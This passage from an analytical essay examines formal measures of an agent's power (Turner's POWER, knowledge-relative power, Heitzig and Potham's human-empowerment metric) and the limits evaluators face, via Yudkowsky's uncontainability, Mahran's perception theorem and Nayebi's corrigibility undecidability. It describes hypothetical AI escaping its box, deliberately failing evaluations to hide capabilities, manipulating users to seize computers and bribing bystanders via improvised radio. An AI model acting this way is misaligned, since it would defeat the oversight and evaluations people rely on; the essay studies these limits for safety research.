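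The same reasoning does not cover a failure that the agent can cause. Suppose a sequence of forty joystick moves makes the program overwrite part of its own memory, after which the game continues from a screen that ordinary play never produces. An agent that knows the sequence can use it at will, so it doesn't matter that ordinary players almost never stumble on it. The agent still receives screens and sends directions, so the interface is unchanged. But the encoding specifies only what the agent sees and sends, not what those forty moves do to the machine. Real systems have found and used physical effects that their designers had not modelled.

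Turner's account can include this trick because the transition probabilities describe what actually happens when the agent sends its moves. True POWER therefore includes it whether or not the evaluator has heard of it, so a score can be objective even when she doesn't know its value.

The trick also violates the condition the account depends on. The result of the fortieth move depends on the previous thirty-nine, and the current screen may not show those earlier moves. If it doesn't, the screen alone is not a Markov state. Turner requires the condition to hold for every possible history, but an evaluator who has watched a million ordinary games has checked it only for the histories in those games.

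Turner's exchange with the critic about a sales chatbot raises a related difficulty. The chatbot's state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. If it can keep writing after the customer has closed the browser window, every message produces a new text, so all states have equal POWER, as with the blog. Turner accepts this result, but the critic objects that some message might manipulate the customer into starting a process that seizes control of other computers. Turner answers that the critic has switched from a decision process about text to one about the wider world, and that POWER would change if the model included the resources available there.

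That is a fair answer about the two processes, but it weakens the claim that the encoding determines which one to use. The chatbot receives and sends the same text in both. An evaluator who wants to know what the chatbot could do to other computers must identify the relevant states herself, because its encoding doesn't contain them. Turner thinks his argument also holds when the agent observes only part of the state, but then the encoding determines only the observations. Two models with different hidden states can predict the same observations and still give different scores if the goals concern the hidden states.

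### An ordinary empirical mistake

Someone on Turner's side can accept all of this and say that the evaluator has made an ordinary empirical mistake. A bridge has a definite breaking load even if the inspector has overlooked a crack, and a more careful inspection would improve her estimate. In the same way, the evaluators who report 3/4 and 4/5 can settle their disagreement by lifting the ceiling panel. If all we could say were that each score is correct in its own model, neither evaluator would have a reason to look.

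*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) challenges this kind of objectivity. It argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of arbitrarily chosen commitments. One of these is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Nearly all agents allow several plausible boundaries, and key quantities can change with the choice. For instance, if an evaluator draws the boundary around the robot's control program, the robot's actions are electrical signals, including patterns that would overheat a motor. An evaluator who draws it at the wheels would instead count turns of the wheels as the actions, and could easily leave out the overheating.

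*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That would be unwelcome to anyone who wants to measure agency, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. A better reply is that speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people can still be right or wrong about a speed once they have stated the frame. The choice of boundary also doesn't affect whether there is a hatch, so the robot can reach the roof wherever the evaluator draws the line between its program and its wheels.

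The comparison with the bridge shows that the evaluator can correct her mistake, but not whether she has. Turner's argument gives her no estimate of how many effects she has missed. If the score is objective, 4/5 is the right answer for a robot with four exits, but that gives her no more reason to trust her own figure of 3/4.

### The limits of the theorems

Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in finite MDPs whose state the agent can fully observe. They caution that most real-world tasks are only partially observable, and that in complex environments even learned policies that outperform humans are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these settings too, but leave this to future work. They also say that irregular randomness in an environment can make the symmetry conditions of one of their main theorems hard to meet. They add that their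 results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

The assumption that the agent acts optimally can only raise the score, because knowledge-relative power never exceeds true POWER. The assumption that the agent sees the whole state can also only raise it, whereas an option missing from the evaluator's model can lower it.

A high score is also limited evidence about behaviour, because most goals may favour a state with a lower score. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between two states with POWER of 3/4 and 2/3. The second is the better choice for two thirds of the goals, because for them the more powerful state is a detour.

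Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether the theorems support the claim that a wide range of AI agents would pursue their aims far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He observes that an agent in the theorems gains power when it is in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. He adds that this notion of power matches none of the three senses of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes.

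That an agent's goals might be benign is a serious problem for someone using the theorems to predict a catastrophe, but it matters less to an evaluator who wants a low score because she doesn't know the agent's goals. Thorstad's point about the notion of power applies to her too, because POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its own goals, which need not come at anyone else's expense. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

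Thorstad also describes an environment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and the robot could instead settle in one of three places outside. If rewards are independent and uniform, entering Dreamland is best for 97% of goals. Once inside, the robot has a POWER of 97/98, or about 0.99, compared with 3/4 if it could choose only among the three places outside.

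Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could remove the threat by teaching agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states equally, which abandons the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. Turner's answer about the ghost commits him to the first option, at least for goals that distinguish between the Dreamland states. His reply about the blog suggests how to handle goals that don't. If every goal gives the same reward to all 97 states, the robot's POWER inside Dreamland falls to 1/2. An evaluator who is worried only about the world outside should choose goals of that kind, which give a robot in Dreamland the same score as one that is switched off.

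## The view that power depends on what the agent knows and can find

On Turner's account, an option counts towards an agent's power even if the agent doesn't know it exists. Turner himself pointed out an awkward consequence in a short talk in June 2020, which appeared on the Alignment Forum under his username, TurnTrout. Suppose a dozen soldiers are about to shoot a prisoner. His average optimal value is probably still quite high, because the soldiers are looking at him, human brains are not secure systems, and some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate them all. For nearly any goal, his optimal policy therefore starts with the twitches and then turns to the goal, yet nobody would say that he has much power.

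Turner offers no evidence that such twitches exist, and they may not. But the argument requires only a sequence of movements that would work and that the prisoner has no way to find, such as dialing the combination of a lock on his cell. If the twitches do exist, true POWER is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. An evaluator who knew everything would give high scores to the prisoner, his guards and any robot that people can see, because each could in principle make the right movements.

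### The agent's own algorithm

Turner's remedy is to ask how well this particular agent could achieve many goals. He treats the agent as an algorithm A, which takes a history h of observations and a goal R and returns a policy, A(h, R). The agent's power is its average success when it follows the policies that A returns:

power of A after history h = E[value of R when the agent follows A(h, R)]

As in POWER, the score is an average over goals. The prisoner's algorithm doesn't return the twitches for any goal, so they add nothing to his score. Turner thinks the definition also makes sense of power in a universe where each agent will take only one course of action, because we can still ask what an agent's algorithm would have returned for a different goal and how well that would have gone.

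Turner and colleagues write pol for the function that takes a goal and returns the best policy the agent knows about. For γ below 1, their version of the measure comes to

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[V_pol(s′)]

To compute it, one draws a goal, lets the agent choose its policy, takes the first action, and measures the reward the policy earns from the next state, s′. Like POWER, it excludes the reward for the present state. If pol always returns an optimal policy, it equals ordinary POWER.

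Knowledge-relative power is as much a matter of fact as true POWER, because the true environment determines how well the chosen policy does. It also depends on what the agent has learned, which can differ between two robots with the same camera and motors in the same spot.

The two measures can differ on which direction gives an agent more power. In the example with 10^(10^10) actions, two of the five places are on the left and three are on the right, including both of the places the agent will never find. With uniform rewards, true POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. For an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions, knowledge-relative power is 2/3 on the left and only 1/2 on the right. If the agent goes left, it gains power it can use, but an evaluator with a complete model would conclude that it had given up power.

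Turner and colleagues add that a limited agent can also gain power by improving pol. An agent that works out a better plan while standing still becomes more powerful, even though its surroundings haven't changed.

### A vault with 10,000 codes

The following calculation is original. An agent can always reach one outcome. A second outcome lies in a vault whose lock has 10,000 possible codes, and the agent may try only one. If the code is wrong, the agent can still take the first outcome. The rewards of the two outcomes are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and we ignore the time a try takes.

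An agent that knows the code gets the better of two outcomes, which is worth 2/3 on average. An agent that knows about the vault but not the code can guess without losing anything when the vault holds the better outcome. Access to the vault is worth 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 on average, and one guess in 10,000 succeeds, so this agent scores 1/2 + 1/60,000. An evaluator who is unaware of the vault gives both agents 1/2.

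| What the agent knows | Knowledge-relative power | Evaluator's score | True POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | 0.6667 | 0.5 | 0.6667 |
| That the code is one of 100 | 0.5017 | 0.5 | 0.6667 |
| That there is a vault | 0.50002 | 0.5 | 0.6667 |
| Nothing about the vault | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6667 |

The evaluator's score is almost exactly right for an agent that knows as little as she does. For the agent with the code it is 1/6 too low, an error 10,000 times as large as for the agent that has to guess. If she wants to know which of the four agents will get into the vault, only one of the scores will badly mislead her. Someone who held that power is a matter of true POWER would instead say that she was equally wrong about all four.

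The evaluator's score can also be too high. Suppose the agent is certain of a code that is wrong, and entering a wrong code triggers an alarm that leaves the agent with nothing. For half of its goals, the agent prefers the vault, so it tries the code and gets 0. For the other half it takes the open outcome, and its average over all goals is 1/3. The evaluator still reports 1/2. Leaving out an action can push her score above knowledge-relative power because having an option it misunderstands can make an agent worse off.

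### Which policies can an agent find?

After the talk, Ben Pace told Turner that a lot seemed to depend on the notion of an attainable policy. Pace did not know how to define which solutions a human can find, or how to tell which ones various AI systems can find. He said an AI might at some point become able to take much more control of the world, and he did not know how to measure when that happens. Turner suggested two ways to limit the algorithm, by giving it only a certain amount of history to learn from and by stopping its search after a certain time. He conceded, "I don't have clean answers for this yet".

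In the vault example, the agent's score depends on how long it can search. If the lock allows n different tries, an agent that starts with no idea of the code scores 1/2 + n/60,000. At one try a second, it reaches 0.56 after an hour and 2/3 after two hours and 47 minutes, the same score as an agent that knew the code from the start. A knowledge-relative score therefore means little unless the evaluator states how long the agent may search, and she also has to know how many failed tries the lock allows. An agent that could hear the lock's mechanism might need far fewer tries than one that tries every code, and an evaluator who couldn't hear the mechanism would not know that.

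Daniel Filan questioned the definition's assumption that an agent takes a goal as an input. A learning algorithm does, but the system it produces may not. A program trained to play one Atari game may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, but it has no input through which an evaluator could give it a different one. Turner agreed that anyone computing the measure for a real agent would have to worry about this, but defended the definition as a conceptual tool for understanding what people mean by power. That defence is enough for the prisoner example, but it is less help to an evaluator who needs a number, because she can't average over goals without a way to vary them.

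Rob Miles asked how power could change over time. An AI system seems to gain power when it gets out of its box, the restricted setting in which its designers run it, but if it can think of a good plan for getting out, it may already have that power. Turner called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect its power to rise on average, because its present estimate already includes everything it expects to happen. It sees itself gaining or losing power only when something surprises it. For example, if it thought escape was too hard and someone then let it out, it would see a large gain.

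For example, suppose the agent without the code has time to wait and believes there is an even chance that someone will reveal the code tomorrow. If we ignore the value of guessing, its power tomorrow will be 2/3 if the code is revealed and 1/2 if not. Its estimate today is the average, 7/12, so it expects no gain, although its power will certainly change.

Under this definition, the answer to Miles's question is therefore a qualified yes. An agent that has a plan for leaving the box, and would use it for most goals, already has the power that the plan brings, provided the plan would work. A plan that the agent trusts but that would fail adds no power, because the plan's value depends on the true environment. The agent's power rises when it thinks of the plan, so an evaluator who waits for it to leave before raising its score is too late. She could be watching the box when the agent thinks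 of the plan and see no change.

### Ability and knowing how

Philosophers drew a similar distinction well before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. In *Power* (2002), Peter Morriss distinguishes ability from epistemic ability, which requires the agent to know how to bring about the result. He concludes that we use concepts of power for several purposes, and that in each case power is best thought of as a form of ability.

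Whether to count options the agent doesn't know about depends on why one is measuring its power. If a child is trapped in a vault, it would be unfair to blame a bystander who doesn't know the code, even though some sequence of key presses would open the door. But the company that makes the vault has to worry about every sequence that opens it, including those no burglar has discovered yet. An evaluator of an AI system wants to know both what the agent could do now with what it knows and what it might do after learning more.

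Logicians have tried to define epistemic ability exactly. In *Doing Without Action Types*, Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021) describe a person who has to pick one card from a face-down deck. She has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds, because that action is open to her, but she lacks the epistemic ability, because she doesn't know which card it is. Their theory represents an action as a restriction on how the future may unfold. An agent sees to it that something is true if it holds in every future that her action leaves open.

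The order of the words turns out to matter. Write ◇ for "it is possible that", K for "the agent knows that", and Does φ for "the agent brings it about that φ". Then we can say two different things about the woman and the queen of diamonds:

- K ◇ Does φ: she knows that some action of hers would bring about φ.
- ◇ K Does φ: some action is open to her such that, in taking it, she would know that it brings about φ.

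The first formula is true of her, since she knows that the queen is in the deck, but the second is false. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, make the same point with a man facing two doors, one of which hides a treasure. He correctly believes that he can get the treasure, but there is no door that he correctly believes will lead him to it. They therefore define power by the second formula, so a thief has the power to open a safe only if he knows its combination.

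Their K stands for correct belief, which is weaker than what most philosophers mean by knowledge. A thief who is convinced for no good reason that a safe's combination is 4071, and happens to be right, therefore has the power to open the safe. This definition suits an evaluator, who has little reason to care whether an agent's true belief is justified.

Lorini and colleagues prove that, in their logic, an agent has a power exactly when it correctly believes that it does. An evaluator, however, can easily be unaware of that power. If their account of power is right, the agent always has the information the evaluator is missing, though the evaluator may not be able to get it.

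Horty and Pacuit argued in 2017 that neither formula captures epistemic ability, and that a theory also needs *action types*, which are general kinds of action, such as entering a certain code, rather than particular acts on particular occasions. On this standard analysis, an agent has the epistemic ability to do something if there is a type of action open to her that she knows will guarantee it. Duijf and colleagues prove that one can translate any model with action types into one without them, in which the second formula gives the same results. The two sides disagree about what the theory needs to contain, but both would say that the woman lacks the epistemic ability to pick the queen.

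These logics are a poor substitute for a score, however. They count only results that an action guarantees, so a burglar who has narrowed the code to two possibilities has no more power than one who has never seen the lock. With one try, the two burglars' knowledge-relative powers would be 7/12 and about 1/2. Lorini and colleagues also leave out sequences of actions, so their definition could not describe a robot that has to move a chair, lift a panel and climb through a hatch. They acknowledge this as an important limitation. They also use "belief" and "awareness" as synonyms, so they cannot separately represent someone who has never thought of the hatch.

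### Measuring how much power people have

The most detailed attempts to turn this view into numbers concern human power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want an AI system, which they call the robot, to increase people's power without guessing their goals. The robot therefore plays the part of the evaluator, and a person is the agent. It computes her power in five steps:

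1. It treats each possible goal as an event, meaning a set of states that she might want to reach. The value of a goal is then the probability that she attains it.
2. It works out how promising each action looks to her. In this calculation she has fixed beliefs about how other people behave, which may be wrong, and she assumes that the robot will do the worst thing it has not ruled out by a commitment.
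3. It predicts what she will do. With some probability she follows habit or social norms. Otherwise she tends to choose the actions that look best to her, and a number β says how reliably she does so.
4. It estimates her actual chance V of attaining each goal if she behaves that way. Here it uses its own real policy and its own predictions about other people in place of her beliefs.
5. It adds up V^ζ over all the goals and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives her power in bits.

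If an agent can attain any of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k. Each goal's probability of success is raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1, so that the measure favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, two certain goals contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals with an even chance of success contribute a total of 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

Steps 2 and 4 separate what she expects from what would happen, much as pol and the true environment do in Turner and colleagues' definition. Suppose she has two possible goals and two buttons, and the robot plans to fulfil a different goal for each button. If it has given her no labels and made no commitments, she expects the worst from both buttons and presses one at random. Her chance of attaining each goal is 1/2, so with ζ = 2 her power is log₂(1/2) = −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, and she is fully rational, her power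 is 1 bit. The robot responds to the buttons the same way in both cases, but she gains two bits because she now knows what they do.

Heitzig and Potham say they assume her pessimism about the robot to give the robot a reason to make commitments. The assumption is not meant to describe her psychology. Their power score is therefore partly meant to steer the robot, and someone who wanted only to measure her power might replace the worst case with what she actually expects.

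In their basic form, the five steps also assume that she can see the whole state of the world and knows what her own actions do. Under these assumptions, a person in front of the vault would know the code. Heitzig and Potham deal with partial observation in a supplement, and their revised metric removes the difficulty in a different way. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the robot starts with a model of how likely she is to take each action in each state, given her goal. That model can describe someone who enters codes at random.

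In the revised metric, her capability for a goal is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process ends before it does. Otherwise, it is the average of her capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. The robot adds up the capabilities, each raised to the power ζ, and takes the logarithm as before. Suppose her current position already satisfies one goal, and the only other goal requires the vault. If we ignore discounting and set ζ = 2, she has 1 bit of power with the code and about 0.00000001 bits without it. A robot that did not know about the vault would calculate zero bits in both cases.

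Heitzig and Potham derive the sum and the logarithm from axioms. One axiom is that adding a goal someone has no chance of attaining should leave her power unchanged. POWER does not satisfy this axiom. In the earlier example with 100 places, the evaluator's score rose when she left 90 of them off her list, because she was averaging over fewer goals. A sum doesn't change when she drops goals she believes to be out of reach. The axioms restrict the formula for her capability for a single goal less, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest workable one.

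On either metric, extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose each of k actions leads to a different goal, and she picks the one she wants with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Her power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 19, which gives her 2.4 bits. With 100 options she picks the wrong one so often that she has only 1.5 bits. An evaluator who had noticed just 19 of the 100 would score her 0.9 bits too high. As with the false code and the alarm, leaving out options here does not give a lower bound on her power. This happens only if she is aware of the options the evaluator missed, since an option that has never occurred to her can't distract her.

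Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 metric in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing her goal. But the set of possible goals included every open cell in the grid, so the experiment didn't test how the metric behaves when something important is missing from that set. They warn that faulty training could produce a world model that is convenient but inaccurate, especially about people, and that the robot could then engage in "wishful thinking" about people's power. They ask for thorough, independent attempts to break the whole approach.

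### The evaluator's missing knowledge

In the grid, the robot understood the person's situation at least as well as she did, so it could tell which doors she was unable to open. An evaluator scoring a more capable AI system understands the system's situation less well than it does, and this is the main objection to knowledge-relative power. To compute it, she needs to know which policy the agent would choose for each goal and what that policy would achieve in the true environment. If her model has no vault, she can't write down the policy of entering the right code or work out its value. Ordinary POWER at least doesn't require her to know which policies the agent would choose, because she can find the optimal policies in her model without knowing anything about the agent.

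She might try to avoid both problems by experiment. If the agent accepts goals as instructions, she could give it a thousand of them and count its successes. But her goals would concern only the outcomes she knows about. None of these goals would give the agent a reason to open the vault, so the agent with the code would do no better than the others. An agent that wanted to hide what it knew could also fail on purpose. And if a goal did lead the agent to reveal a dangerous option, she would learn of the option by seeing the agent use it.

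A defender of the view can reply that it at least identifies the right quantity, even if that quantity is hard to measure. Astronomers knew they wanted the distance to the stars long before they could measure it. The evaluator's score is harmless for one agent and badly wrong for another in the same room, and only a measure that depends on knowledge explains why. The view also leaves the evaluator less to discover. She would have to find every option, including twitches that nobody will ever think of, to get true POWER right, but for knowledge-relative power she can ignore the loose grating under the cabinet as long as the robot doesn't know about it either.

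This is a fair reply, but it may not hold for long. The robot may look under the cabinet tomorrow, so a score that was correct when she computed it can become too low without any change to the room. To allow for this, she could assume that the robot will eventually find everything in her own model, but then she is computing modelled POWER again, which still leaves out the hatch.

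## The view that an evaluator's model cannot bound a more capable agent

Once someone lifts the ceiling panel, the evaluator can add the hatch to her model and correct her score. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that a sufficiently capable agent may have options that its evaluator would not recognise as options even if someone described them to her in full. If he is right, her score can give her a lower bound on the agent's power but not an upper bound.

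### Cognitive uncontainability

Yudkowsky developed the argument in short articles for Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, usually because it is cleverer than we are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. But a program that is less competent than people overall can also be uncontainable if it surprises them by searching a part of a large domain that they find hard to think about.

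Surprises of this kind need not make a power score wrong. Optimal value is a maximum over every policy in the model, so the evaluator doesn't have to think of the best policy herself. If she writes down the rules of chess, her model includes every legal move, even those Deep Blue would choose and she would never consider. The game is far too large for her to compute exact values, but her model of it is complete. When Deep Blue moves, she can see that the move is legal and follow its consequences on the board.

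*Strong* uncontainability is worse because the agent knows facts that we don't and uses them to form strategies that rely on causal domains (parts of how the world works) that we cannot currently model. Yudkowsky imagines asking someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house. That person could understand the problem and suggest clever solutions, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even if they saw its exact blueprint, they would not expect it to cool anything until they had learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

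Suppose a tenth-century evaluator scores a modern engineer, using a model so detailed that it includes every way of cutting and joining metal. Her list of actions then includes building the air conditioner, but she gets the transition probabilities wrong and expects the finished machine to leave the house as hot as before. If she computed the best policy for cooling a house, it would use the stream. Seeing the blueprint would not change her score. The other evaluator corrects her own score as soon as she sees the hatch because she already knows what a hole in a ceiling makes possible.

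Running the air conditioner would also correct the tenth-century evaluator, since she would feel the cold air even if she couldn't explain it. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might have powers that we could not understand even after seeing them, as a chimpanzee would not understand an air conditioner. Either way, an evaluator who wants a score before the agent acts can't wait to see the option used.

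To be strongly uncontainable, an agent must be able to think of the strategies and have actions available that set them in motion. An engineer locked in an empty cell still knows about compressors but can't build one. Yudkowsky accepts that we can contain any agent at tic-tac-toe, so long as the game consists only of marks on a grid. Strong uncontainability therefore depends on the agent, the evaluator and the domain, and the same agent may be uncontainable in one domain but not in another.

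### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions. First, its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones. Second, we can't easily prove from what we know of its mechanics that some event is impossible or some goal unreachable.

Chess as a formal game meets the first condition much better than the second. Even the strongest player cannot move a bishop off the colour it starts on, or checkmate a lone king with only a king and bishop. Formal tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

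For someone computing a score, the second condition matters more. She doesn't need to be able to search the space of strategies if some law limits what all of them can achieve. For example, a robot whose battery holds one kilowatt-hour cannot use that energy to lift a one-tonne load more than about 367 metres, and she can know this without listing the ways it might try. But this limit applies only to the energy in the battery, and the robot might find another source of power, such as a wall socket.

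Yudkowsky claims that almost all real-world problems are rich, or could be for all we know, because most real things interact with many others. A chess player in a real room can annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. Even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a physical machine, and in a hypothetical example on Arbital, such a program uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

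These examples show that the boundaries of a game are a poor guide to what a player can do. They are weaker evidence for strong uncontainability. We understand bribery and radio well enough to add them to a model as soon as someone mentions them, but the tenth-century evaluator could not have done the same with the air conditioner.

### The arguments on each side

Yudkowsky gives two kinds of argument for expecting strong uncontainability. One concerns complicated domains that are only partly understood, and his example is human psychology. It seems to have many unknown pathways, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. An agent that can talk to people can act in this domain.

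The other argument is from history. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both belonged to the same species. Yudkowsky asks why we should think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

The comparison is less direct than it looks, because the two centuries differed mainly in what people had learned over a thousand years of experiments and shared records. It therefore supports the claim that an agent with far more knowledge than its evaluator would be uncontainable. But a more capable machine that started with human knowledge would still have to acquire the extra facts. It might infer them from data that people already have, which would be hard to notice, or it might need experiments that an evaluator could watch.

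Ignorance has also led people to expect too much. Many medieval alchemists believed they could turn lead into gold with furnaces and reagents. An evaluator who shared that belief would have counted an option that a chemist did not have, just as the robot's evaluator counted one door too many because of the mural.

Yudkowsky argues against uncontainability with the example of turning lead into gold. We have observed the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules. We can therefore believe that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. He needs that restriction because nuclear reactions can turn one element into another. An evaluator who relies on such a limit must also know that the agent can use only chemistry.

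His other counterargument uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many stars. If the laws of physics allowed some agent to travel faster than light to places it had never visited, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that no future discovery will make such travel possible. However, this kind of evidence covers only powers whose use near another star would be noticeable from Earth, which excludes an unknown way to persuade a guard or get data out of a sealed computer.

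The arguments on the two sides apply to different settings. Physics and chemistry may be good grounds for limiting what a machine could do in a sealed steel box, but they are much weaker grounds if people can visit the machine. Yudkowsky asks whether designers could restrict an AI's channels so tightly that it could not exploit human psychology and that its other effects on the outside world gave it no interesting options. He does not settle whether the highest reasonable probability of success, under the best conditions, is closer to 20% or 80%.

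### At least one chance in three

Yudkowsky proposes that we give any superintelligence a probability of at least 1/3 of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. Such an oracle could only report whether mathematical statements have proofs from the standard axioms of set theory.

He supports the claim by arguing that real things interact with many others, and illustrates this with the ways to cheat at chess. He introduces the figure to give "almost all" and "might be" a precise meaning, and does not derive it from a count of past cases or a model. A reader who puts more weight on known physics could choose 1/10 without contradicting any evidence he gives. The figure also applies to superintelligences, so it does not give an evaluator a probability for a robot that is only somewhat more capable than she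 is. It covers uncontainability in general, including the kind that Deep Blue had, which need not make a power score wrong.

Suppose the evaluator nevertheless gives strong uncontainability a probability of 1/3, and trusts her model otherwise. If every option in her model is real, true POWER in the uncontainable case could lie anywhere between her score and 1. In the room with three exits and uniform rewards, her expected value for true POWER is then between 0.75 and

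2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/6,

or about 0.83. The range is much wider for goals that only one outcome can satisfy. In the earlier example with 100 places, of which she believed the robot could reach nine, her expected value is between 0.09 and 0.39. To narrow either range, she would need some idea of how much the unknown options could achieve, and the probability of 1/3 does not give her one.

### What an observer cannot tell about herself

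Yudkowsky's argument is informal. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a related limit from a single assumption. Let Σ be the set of stimuli, the things that an observer might be shown. A perception map P gives each stimulus a percept, and two stimuli look the same to the observer if they have the same percept. P therefore divides Σ into cells, with a separate cell for each group of stimuli that she can't tell apart. Mathematicians call such a division a partition. The assumption is that an observer's behaviour depends on a stimulus only through its percept. It follows that for any f that the observer computes from her percepts,

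if f(s) = g(P(s)) and P(s) = P(s′), then f(s) = f(s′).

An evaluator who computes a power score from what she perceives must give the same score to two rooms that look identical to her, even if one has a hatch behind the ceiling panel and the other does not. True POWER is 4/5 in the room with the hatch and 3/4 in the room without it, so any score she gives will be wrong by at least 0.025 in one of them. If asked whether there is anything she cannot see, she must also give the same answer in both rooms, so her answer cannot reveal the hatch. An observer therefore cannot use her own perceptions of things shown to her separately to discover which differences she cannot perceive.

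A second observer may reveal differences that the first cannot detect. Mahran's worked example uses twenty solutions to a problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge that reads only the final answers sorts the solutions into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. A longer marking scheme does not help this judge if it still covers only the final answers. Another judge that reads only the reasoning sorts the solutions into two cells, but together the two judges can tell all twenty apart.

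Mahran proves that a new observer lets a group distinguish more if and only if the observer can tell apart two things that every existing member confuses. For example, ten colleagues who look only at the walls are no better than one, but a colleague who looks at the ceiling could help a lot, even if he notices less overall.

The evaluator may not know whether to believe him. If he gives different answers about two rooms that look the same to her, she learns that he can tell them apart, but not that his answers are right. Any test she could mark herself would have to accept the same answers for both rooms. She could ask a third person to check him, but she would then have the same doubt about that person. Mahran concludes that nobody in such a chain can certify that the chain began with an adequate observer.

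The theorem applies to any observer who satisfies the assumption, however intelligent, and follows almost directly from the definitions. It does not imply that a particular evaluator has a blind spot, or that her blind spot contains anything that would change a score. She could still find the hatch by acting, because the room with the panel lifted is a new stimulus, as is a photograph that shows the two ceilings side by side. Mahran also treats perception as exact, but acknowledges that real discrimination is noisy and comes in degrees.

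The theorem also doesn't capture why the air conditioner is hard to recognise. The tenth-century evaluator can easily tell the blueprint of a working machine from one with a pipe missing, so the two are in different cells. She still makes the same prediction for both because she doesn't know what the pipe is for. Mahran says telling two things apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient. Someone who notices more detail could therefore help the evaluator who has missed a hatch, but the tenth-century evaluator would need someone to teach her some physics before she could recognise the air conditioner.

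### Complete knowledge and the halting problem

Even an evaluator who knows everything about an agent and its environment could be unable to tell whether the agent will ever do something forbidden. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves this for violations of *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct an agent or shut it down. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

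The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program, we can build an agent that takes one forbidden action if the program stops and otherwise does nothing. A checker that could determine, for every agent, whether it will misbehave would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

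*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion, arguing that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. It assumes that a superintelligence includes every program a universal computer could run, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, answered that this impossibility does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

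Nayebi's proof applies even to a very simple agent, because a few lines of code are enough to run a program and act when it stops. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that an agent becomes harder to bound as it grows more capable than its evaluator. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the agent knowing something the evaluator doesn't, whereas in Nayebi's proof the evaluator may know everything the agent knows.

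The result also concerns unlimited time, while POWER gives little weight to the distant future. Suppose the lock on the hatch is controlled by a computer with unlimited memory, which runs one step of a program at each time step and opens the lock if the program ever stops. The evaluator knows all this but may have no way to determine whether the robot will ever have its fourth exit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, however, everything that happens after step t can add at most γ^t to POWER. With γ = 0.99, she can simulate the program for 1,000 steps and ignore the rest, and her score will be too low by less than 0.00005. For the same reason, a catastrophe at step 5,000 would hardly affect her score, so an evaluator who needs to know whether something will ever happen should not rely on the score.

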